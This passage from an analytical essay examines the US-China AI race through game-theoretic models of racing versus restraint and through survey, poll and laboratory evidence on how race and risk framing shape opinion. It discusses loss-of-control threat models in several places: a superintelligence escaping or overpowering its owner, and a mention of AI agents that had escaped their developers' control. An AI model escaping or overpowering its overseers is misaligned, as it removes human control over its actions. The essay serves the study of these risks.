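So far, defeat in the game has been mild. People who urge haste usually fear that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes could let it overwhelm the others militarily. Suppose restraining alone is therefore worth −10 instead of 0, before counting the catastrophe. With risks of 12 and 20 percent, a state should now restrain only if it is about 96 percent sure its rival will too. Raising the risk from two racers to 30 percent barely changes that figure.

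Hardly any government could be that sure of a rival. An official who believes the winner would gain a decisive advantage can fully account for the shared catastrophe and still have good reason to race.

The harm assigned to the catastrophe is also open to dispute. Setting it at 20 makes the catastrophe only twice as bad as defeat, which seems far too low for human extinction. At 200, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, even with defeat at −10. A believer in the race can reply by treating defeat as worse than that. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes their warning that similar thinking could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk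 of losing control of AI.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example of a state that knowingly takes such a gamble. In their example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because 10 percent is less than 20.

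The comparison looks different for humanity as a whole. If a Chinese system had the same 10 percent chance of escaping control, the chance of that disaster would be 2 percent if the United States held back, rather than 10 percent if it built. Building would therefore halve the danger to the United States as a state but make the danger to humanity five times as large. Most of the people who would bear the extra risk are not American and have no say in the decision. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, considered a catastrophe for humanity worse than defeat. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

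Katzke and Futerman argue, without relying on Compton's ranking, that believing in a decisive advantage undermines the case for racing, even for a state that cares only about its own survival. A decisive advantage would have to appear very suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual advance, and it would have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. But a system that improves so fast leaves little time to work out how to control it, and a system that could overpower any army could also overpower its owner's. A rival that expected the advantage would also have a reason to attack first. Anyone who puts defeat at −10 therefore has to raise the chance of catastrophe too.

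How far this weakens the case for racing depends on the assumed risks and payoffs. If the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent with one racer and 60 percent with two, a state needs to be only about 57 percent sure that its rival will hold back, down from 96 percent. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about restraint. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice once the rival is about 11 percent likely to do the same. They conclude that compliance checks could be far from perfect.

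But they also assume that states see being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome, though in their table it is only 1 point worse than a mutual race. The threshold is low largely because that gap is small.

Some analysts doubt that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat, and others expect spying to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, the payoff from losing the race is closer to 0 than to −10, and a state needs much less confidence in its rival's restraint to justify its own.

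### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can also race more or less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

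Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is small, a weak team can beat a strong one by dropping its precautions.

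Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that gives up a tiny amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because a rival with the same level of safety would have succeeded with probability s. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier for nothing, at an average cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

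s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, and a greater role for skill increases it.

If all the teams can see one another's capabilities, only the top two matter. To overtake the leader, the second team has to set its safety lower than the leader's by Δ, the size of the lead. This stops being worthwhile once the leader has cut its own safety to Δ/e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) will therefore accept a 70 percent chance of disaster to stay in front.

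With μ at 2, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information increased the danger. A leading team that sees a strong rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions, which a team that knows nothing about capabilities lacks. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against more rivals.

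AI developers are closest to the bottom row, since they can follow one another's progress through public tests, and the best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. In this model, a small gap is dangerous when both sides can see it. The number of teams is harder to estimate. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But few of those projects could pay for the computing power that the leading companies use.

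The teams in the model are fully aware of the danger and include the disaster in their calculations, but they cut safety anyway. Critics of the race frame therefore cannot stop a race merely by putting catastrophe on the agenda if the rivals dislike each other and cannot make a binding agreement.

However, the model leaves out the first existential question, whether anyone should build such a system at all. Every team has to compete, and any team can be completely safe if it accepts a lower score. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, teams don't have that option, and only staying out of the race would avoid the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also set aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, as people who really think "Better dead than Red" would. They acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving every team the same enmity and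 letting the teams go straight to the final result without reacting to each other.

Later models qualify the finding about information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that learn about a rival's capability compete less if they find they are far apart and more if they find they are close. In the same model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that the state is not very capable.

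Hatz, citing work by Stafford and colleagues, reports that investment in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner, much as drivers who trust their brakes may go faster. To prevent this, a law that required testing would have to set a standard that a model must meet before release, because paying for safety research would not by itself slow anyone down.

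### Dangers from talk, from racing and from winning

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction between talk of a race and an actual race matters most in an assurance game, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference because each side races whatever it expects. A Chinese official who thinks American restraint is 60 percent likely, for example, has just enough confidence to favour restraint in the middle column of the invented game. If the official then reads President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and lowers the estimate to 40 percent, the official will recommend racing, even though no American laboratory has changed its plans.

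Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore also look for other descriptions of the rush to develop AI, ones that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. Such a description could raise the official's estimate again, but only if the official believed it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an actual race would also leave less time for safety research, draw people and money away from it, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to share their findings. A race would make war more likely too. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each misjudge the balance of power and expect to win. A government that feared a sudden attack might hand decisions about nuclear launches to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

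Winning has dangers even if the winner keeps control of its system. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat any foreign army would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. Americans who want to win to protect democracy would depend on the goodwill of a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. A race makes this danger worse because the winner has to build the system quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

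### Whether warnings of catastrophe feed the race

Adding the catastrophe to the calculation means talking about it, and some critics, including the AI Now Institute, think such talk makes the race worse. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), an editorial in the journal Nature, argues that talk of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations that want to benefit from it and control it. It adds that such talk helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the arguments for regulating them. The title refers to a separate complaint, that talk of doomsday hides the harms AI already does.

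The invented game shows how a warning could have this effect. Someone who warns about superintelligence claims both that it would be enormously powerful and that people might be unable to control it. The first claim makes losing the race look worse, while the second makes racing look more dangerous, so a listener who accepts only the first will want to hurry. The 2022 chip controls give this account some support, since several of the officials behind them came from circles that worried about existential risk.

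*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to start a war to prevent it. The same disbelief leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control, so it can make war less likely but loss of control more likely.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Running the game made its organizers considerably more worried about war. If players think that the first state to deploy a transformative AI will gain a decisive advantage, those who are behind may launch risky attacks just before a rival deploys one. Players representing China usually took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, and players representing AI companies were the least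 responsible. Because the participants knew what the game was about, these observations are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what governments would do.

The danger raised in this objection is real, but it does not follow that silence about a shared catastrophe would be safer. In the late 2010s, Mark Zuckerberg and the defence contractors invoked the race with China without any theory of superintelligence. Trump's advisers wanted to win even though they doubted that AGI was near. Governments can therefore race without hearing the warning, and if they do, they lack the main reason to stop.

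A warning about AI is more likely to backfire and speed up the race if it dwells on how much power the winner would have. A warning about losing control of AI gives a government less reason to hurry, since winning the race would not protect it.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed. In a paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, she argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may miscalculate, and that faster development would shorten this period. Miles Brundage's "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", in the same collection, takes the opposite side. Kreps's proposal could reduce the risk of a war that begins with a misjudgement, but it would leave less time to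 learn how to control AGI. Her argument also conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams are safest when they are uncertain about their capabilities.

### Racing in order to be safe

Some prominent supporters of racing acknowledge the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of its lead to make its systems safe. In his view, the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, since in its model a leader that knows the size of its lead chooses more safety when that lead is larger. But the model assigns the lead by chance and leaves out the risks that a country takes to gain it.

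Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma in this plan. A wide American lead would give China a reason to attack before it was too late, for example by disabling data centres. China might stay calm if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare time for safety. If China could steal the American results, the lead would disappear anyway.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also objects that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on who holds office at the critical moment. He assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

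Dario Amodei's "entente" of democracies has the same structure: build first, then share the benefits with rivals that agree to stop competing with the democracies. To Beijing, though, a promise that the winner will achieve military superiority means defeat. In the terms of the invented game, Amodei's essay gave China reason to expect about −10 if it alone held back. That makes Chinese restraint less likely, which also reduces the chance of the safer outcome Amodei hoped for.

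Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using threats to change the payoffs. Their plan, which Hatz summarises, adapts the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each power could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure, and fear of sabotage would deter both from trying to dominate through superintelligence. They also want the United States to become more competitive in AI and to keep dangerous systems away from rogue actors.

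If the threat worked, a state could restrain itself without fearing defeat, because it could stop its rival's project. It could also do so without trusting its rival, an option neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei offers. But the threat has to be believable. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. It also notes, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so a government might go that far if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The plan might then prevent a loss of control by risking nuclear war.

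All three positions address what happens if one side wins, which most political talk of a race leaves out. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect the winner to be generous and careful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang try to make sure that nobody wins outright.

### What models can and cannot prove

In the invented game, the argument "we have to race because they will" is correct in the first column and wrong in the last. The rival is equally hostile in both, and only the risk of a shared catastrophe differs. Anyone who says that a race is inevitable is therefore making a claim about the size of that risk, perhaps without realising it.

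No model can show how large the risk actually is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. In the invented game, the better choice reverses depending on whether joining a race adds 8 or 18 percentage points to the risk, and the evidence Hadshar describes is too uncertain to show which figure is right. A government could still use the game to find out which disagreements matter. For example, with defeat set at 0 and a catastrophe at 20, advisers whose estimates of the added risk ranged from 15 to 40 points would all reach the same decision, so they would not need to agree on an exact figure.

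These games also treat each state as a single person who chooses once. In practice, a president may leave office before the consequences arrive, and a company may gain from racing even when its country does not. Governments choose repeatedly and can watch each other, which could build trust or allow one of them to cheat. Laboratory experiments can test how people play such games, but not whether a cabinet would weigh extinction the same way.

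The result also depends on what counts as restraint. Katzke and Futerman mean an agreement not to build superintelligence, which would leave the two countries free to compete over everything else. They think this would be fairly easy to verify, because building superintelligence would need enormous data centres that a rival could observe from outside. They accept that this would change if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller sites or needed much less computing power. If restraint instead means giving up AI in hospitals, factories and ordinary weapons, no government will accept it, and a rival could hardly check.

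## Survey experiments and polls on race and safety

In the invented game, one boast from President Trump turned an official from restraint to racing. Researchers have tested whether words sway real people that easily, though mostly on members of the public. They give randomly chosen groups different texts about AI or China and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between their answers is evidence that the text caused it, a kind of evidence that speeches and lobbying records can't provide.

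### The arms-race experiment of 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on the AI race with 2,000 American adults in 2018. They published it in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a longer survey report. All participants first read that an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and command systems. One group read nothing more, while the other three each read a short news article as well.

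The nationalist article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council. The war-risk article warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely and quoted Elon Musk. The common-humanity article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both.

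Only the war-risk article had a clear effect, and only on the first statement, where it lowered agreement. The chapter gives the fall as "27%" but doesn't specify what this is a percentage of. Readers answered by degree of agreement, and Zhang and Dafoe report a difference of this kind elsewhere in the survey in points on a five-point scale. The figure is probably a fall of 0.27 points, or about 7 percent of such a scale's range. It almost certainly does not mean that 27 percent of the readers changed their minds.

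It is unclear why Musk's article worked and Hawking's did not, since both carried the same warning. Hawking's hopeful appeal may have softened the warning, readers may have responded to the two men differently, or the difference may be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons (three articles and two statements) with about 500 people in each group, so one clear result among the six is modest evidence.

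The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so it was not a neutral baseline. The experiment can therefore show what an article adds once people have heard about the race, but not how the race frame affects people who haven't. The nationalist article may have had no effect because such appeals are weak, or because the opening prompt had already influenced participants in the same way.

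Zhang and Dafoe's most useful result, which doesn't depend on the articles, is that a person's view of military investment predicted almost nothing about their view of cooperation. The correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05, and 29 percent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. Readers of the war-risk article were somewhat more inclined to treat the two policies as alternatives, but even among them the correlation was only −0.12. In 2018, many Americans wanted both racing and cooperation, though politicians and their critics often present them as opposites.

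### Reminders of China

Yeung and Xu, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, surveyed 3,335 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans in September 2023. One group read nothing. Three others read a warning, drawn from real intelligence reports, that China's military build-up, subsidies and theft of information had made it "the top threat to U.S. technological competitiveness". The warning differed only in its source, which was the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. To reinforce the warning, Yeung and Xu then had readers write down what they thought of it.

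All three versions raised support for assertive policies, including higher military spending, less trade with China and limits on scientific exchange. Supporters of the two parties responded in largely the same way, even when the warning came from the other party's president. But readers did not become significantly more likely to call China a threat, perhaps because so many already thought it was one. The warning may have made an existing belief more prominent, as in Robert Entman's account of framing.

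The warning about a threat from China did not mention AI, so the experiment shows only how Americans respond to one part of the race frame. But the warning made Americans of both parties more willing to accept limits on scientific exchange, which would make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on AI safety.

Lee, Larsen and Wu test the race frame more directly in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*. They reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of either US-China competition in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, then asked how willing they were to share personal data with private companies, the central government and local government. The reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies.

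Gilad Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice" describes a government giving up oversight for speed. In this experiment, individuals said they would give up some privacy when they thought of the rivalry. Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely reason, because the effect was stronger among men and the college-educated. That evidence is indirect, since neither being male nor having a degree is a measure of nationalism. People may also guard their data more closely when a company actually asks for it than their stated willingness suggests.

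Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, argues that the same nationalist feelings can lead people both to support their own country's AI and to reject a foreign product. If so, the race frame could make the public lenient towards domestic developers and strict towards foreign ones, which is roughly what opponents of regulation in Washington have asked for.

### Articles about risks and benefits

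Other experiments have left China out and varied only whether people read about AI's dangers or its promise. In May 2024, about 1,700 Americans read one of two mock news articles of roughly 400 words, while about 1,300 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The first article described better diagnoses, personalised teaching and facial recognition that improves public safety. The second covered the same subjects but focused on errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write.

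On a seven-point scale, readers of the second article rated federal regulation of AI 0.21 points more important than did people who had read neither. They also agreed 0.31 points more strongly that, before releasing more AI applications, scientists should understand all the problems that might arise. Reading the first article did not reduce support for regulation.

A narrower positive message, about AI's environmental benefits, did reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of 2,142 Americans about these benefits and others about AI's environmental costs. The positive message also raised support for subsidising AI adoption.

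The first of these experiments is somewhat encouraging for advocates of testing rules, because reading about ordinary harms was enough to increase support for federal regulation. But each participant in the two experiments read only one side, so the results don't show how such a message would fare against the reply that China will win, which voters in a real campaign would also hear.

### Ratings and forced choices

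Polls record opinions at one moment and are not usually meant to change them, but the form of a question can influence the answer as much as an article does. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) report how Americans rated the importance of leading in AI, without mentioning any downside. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a poll in which the firm Change Research asked voters to choose between the lead and stricter rules.

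*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), a Semafor article, reports a third kind of comparison, from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign. The campaign is a coalition of creative organisations whose members include actors, musicians and writers. AI threatens their work, so they have an interest in showing that the public wants guardrails and copyright protection.

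| Poll | People asked | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important it is "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence (AI)" | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | Importance of US world leadership in AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest") | 72% gave 6 or more; 37% gave 10 |
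| RAND, spring 2025 | The same people | Concern if China became the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more; 38% gave 10 |
| Swartz, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | Majority for stricter rules |
| Swartz, 23–28 March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development | Majority in favour |
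| Jones, March 2026 | Americans | AI guardrails and copyright protection; the importance of leading China in technology | Guardrails and copyright more popular |

In the table, the phrase about ceding the lead is Swartz's description of the choice.

RAND reports "a resounding yes" on whether Americans see AI as a contest their country must win, but its respondents answered a different question. They could give American leadership the highest mark without giving up anything, including safety rules that might slow American companies down.

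Suppose all 100 voters in a town rate the importance of an American lead in AI at 7 out of 10. Sixty of them rate safety rules at 8, and the other forty rate them at 6. A pollster who asks only about the lead will report that everyone considers it important, while one who makes the voters choose will report that they favor the rules 60 to 40. Both reports accurately describe the same opinions.

The March 2025 survey by Change Research shows the same thing with real voters. Majorities wanted to keep America's lead and preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. A senator can cite one result to argue for speed or the other to argue for a testing rule. The Semafor headline could be misread in a similar way, because it compares the popularity of several positions and a person can favour both guardrails and beating China.

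Forced choices have weaknesses of their own. The question assumes that stricter rules and the lead conflict, which is what Abiri and his opponents disagree about. The word "potentially" makes the loss sound uncertain, and more voters might choose the lead if they were told that China would certainly take it. The question also doesn't specify how strict the rules would be or how far the United States would fall behind. Answers differ by party, but Swartz reports that even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it when the lead was at stake.

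Many people choose a middle course when pollsters offer one. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI, found little support for either stopping AI development or letting industry proceed without restrictions. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME that people "overwhelmingly want" development with guardrails. In the same poll, 63 percent of voters thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. The public can therefore support both guardrails at home and restrictions on a rival, a combination also found in Dario Amodei's 2026 proposals.

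The answers also depend on what people believe about the contest. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 poll, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. They rated China's position more highly than the model comparisons support. This impression dates back to at least 2018, when 45 percent of the people Zhang and Dafoe asked about China called its AI research above average, and 36 percent of a separate group said the same of America's.

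Thinking that China leads does not by itself make people want to catch up. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe that the United States is ahead, but they were also more likely to call leadership extremely or very important, by 54 percent to 34 percent. The age gap was wider, as 56 percent of people aged 65 and over gave those answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

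A striking event may also shift opinion. Issues & Insights (2025) reported that DeepSeek's apparent leap past its rivals bothered Americans "quite a bit", based on a poll taken on 29–31 January 2025, just after the news had sent stock markets down. For the same reason, the polls in the table may be a poor guide to opinion in the autumn of 2026, when the news covered AI agents that had escaped their developers' control.

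### Preferences in China and other countries

The Chinese government would have to at least tolerate any agreement to restrain AI, and American polls don't measure opinion in China. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can calculate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked at either the national or the international level.

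People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56 percent of the time and those that favoured innovation 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government over private authority and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap is solid evidence that people prefer safety, but they still often picked a proposal that favoured innovation when they liked its other features or disliked the alternative.

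Respondents also rated each proposal separately, and even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. As in the American polls, people mildly approved of nearly every kind of AI regulation but still preferred some kinds to others when they had to choose.

The overall averages do not show how preferences differed by country. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans showed no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules. This matters for diplomacy because the agreement of the US and Chinese governments would matter most, and neither public favors international rules. Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety, while the preference for it in China was weak enough to be due to chance (p = 0.072).

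Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Chinese and American answers reflect their countries' positions as the leading AI powers, much as national interests shape opinion on trade and the environment. Chinese respondents might also hesitate to rank international authority above their own government's, even in an anonymous survey. The proposals did not mention a rival country. An American who is neutral about "international" rules might object strongly to rules the United States had negotiated with China, or might welcome them as a limit on China.

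Across the seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, where the danger most obviously crosses borders. But people who see AI as dangerous do not necessarily want less of it in their armed forces. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI, ranging from decision support without lethal force to weapons that kill with no human control. Those weapons were the least popular use in every country.

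The three researchers had expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of military AI, but these people were more supportive. Support was also higher among people with hawkish views and those who believed in AI's benefits, and belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who see greater risks regard military AI as a strategic necessity, which would fit the claim that warnings about AI can intensify the race. However, the survey did not test framing, so it doesn't show that reading about the risks makes people want more military AI. In 2018, reading about the risk of war had made Americans want less investment in military AI.

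### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

People who describe AI as a shared danger often talk about extinction, and the 2023 editorial in Nature said such talk hides present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, says such critics want to push the subject "aside, or into the distant future".

Müller and Spielkamp argue the objection more fully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but reject ranking them by multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people. The product would outweigh any harm to people alive now, so discrimination and surveillance would rank lower before anyone had discussed rights or justice. They add that the probability is a guess, because nobody has observed repeated trials of superintelligence.

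Müller and Spielkamp also think AI companies are comfortable talking about extinction, because profits continue if a superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule against biased hiring software, they argue, would cost the companies money much sooner. As evidence that priorities have shifted, they cite $336 million in Open Philanthropy grants for AI safety research. They also cite a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

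Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives do distract people, using three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not tone. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

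The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, compared with no headlines.

| What participants judged | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |
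| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk. Distraction from present harms would appear as negative figures in the lower three rows, but the only negative figure there is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third study. In the first study, the extinction headlines even increased concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

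These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence against AlgorithmWatch, whose evidence concerns grants and Senate staff. A survey participant can rate two dangers 9 out of 10, and a voter can want both safety rules and a lead over China, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the outcomes, which is closer to the committee's choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings.

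AlgorithmWatch's case is also incomplete, because a large grant for safety research does not show that the money would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination. To show displacement, AlgorithmWatch would need to find a funder or committee that had planned to deal with a present harm but dropped it in favour of extinction risk. Until someone finds one, the objection remains plausible as a claim about institutions but poorly supported as a claim about the public.

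Talk of an AI race may hide present harms. The AI Now Institute argues that it protects companies by making any call for accountability look harmful to the national interest. A campaigner against biased software and a researcher worried about superintelligence therefore hear the same reply, that the rules they propose would help China.

Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for groups that try to engage the public with AI policy, argue that messages about it have not produced lasting mobilisation. They write that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing in the message about their own lives. Concern about AI rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, fear of losing a job could win votes for a testing rule, but it would do less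 for an agreement with China, since a government can protect its own workers without one.

### From voters to negotiators

Governments often ignore public opinion on AI. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that people in six countries were far less enthusiastic about loosening AI rules than governments were. Lundgren and Tallberg find that, of the main regulatory approaches, the American one is the worst match for their survey respondents' preferences, even among Americans. A frame could therefore change voters' preferences without changing government policy.

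Negotiators may also respond to the same text differently from the public. Researchers usually study the two groups separately, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* distinguishes surveys of the public from those of experts and policymakers. The well-paid and highly educated professionals in the seven-country survey put less weight on safety than other people did, but few of them will negotiate with China. An official who negotiates with China has heard the arguments for years, has intelligence reports and advisers, and answers to a president. One more article is unlikely to affect that official the way it affects someone who has barely thought about the subject.

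The survey questions are also much vaguer than the terms of a negotiation. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents could agree to give up "some of the U.S.'s advantages" without deciding which ones. A negotiator has to specify how many chips a country may put in one data centre, who may inspect it and what happens after a violation, and two voters who both favour cooperation could disagree about all of these terms.

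Public opinion can still limit what a government is willing to offer. In Yeung and Xu's experiment, warnings about China raised support among voters of both parties for restricting scientific exchange, so an American president who proposed joint safety research soon after such warnings could expect opposition from both. But many voters want both military investment and cooperation. A president could probably keep funding military AI while negotiating limits on the most dangerous systems, without having to persuade those voters that the race was over.

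## Laboratory experiments on labels, threats and bargaining

Survey respondents can favour cooperation with China without giving anything up. In laboratory games, a player's choices affect everyone's winnings, and researchers can change the description of a game while keeping its payoffs the same.

### One game under two names

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had pairs of Stanford undergraduates and pairs of Israeli fighter pilots play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Half of the students played it as the "Wall Street Game" and half as the "Community Game". The pilots played in Hebrew, with a similar pair of names. The rules and payoffs were identical under both names.

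About two-thirds of the students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game. The name also affected play over the whole game. Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), a law-school handout, adds that most Wall Street players ended with fewer points, individually and collectively.

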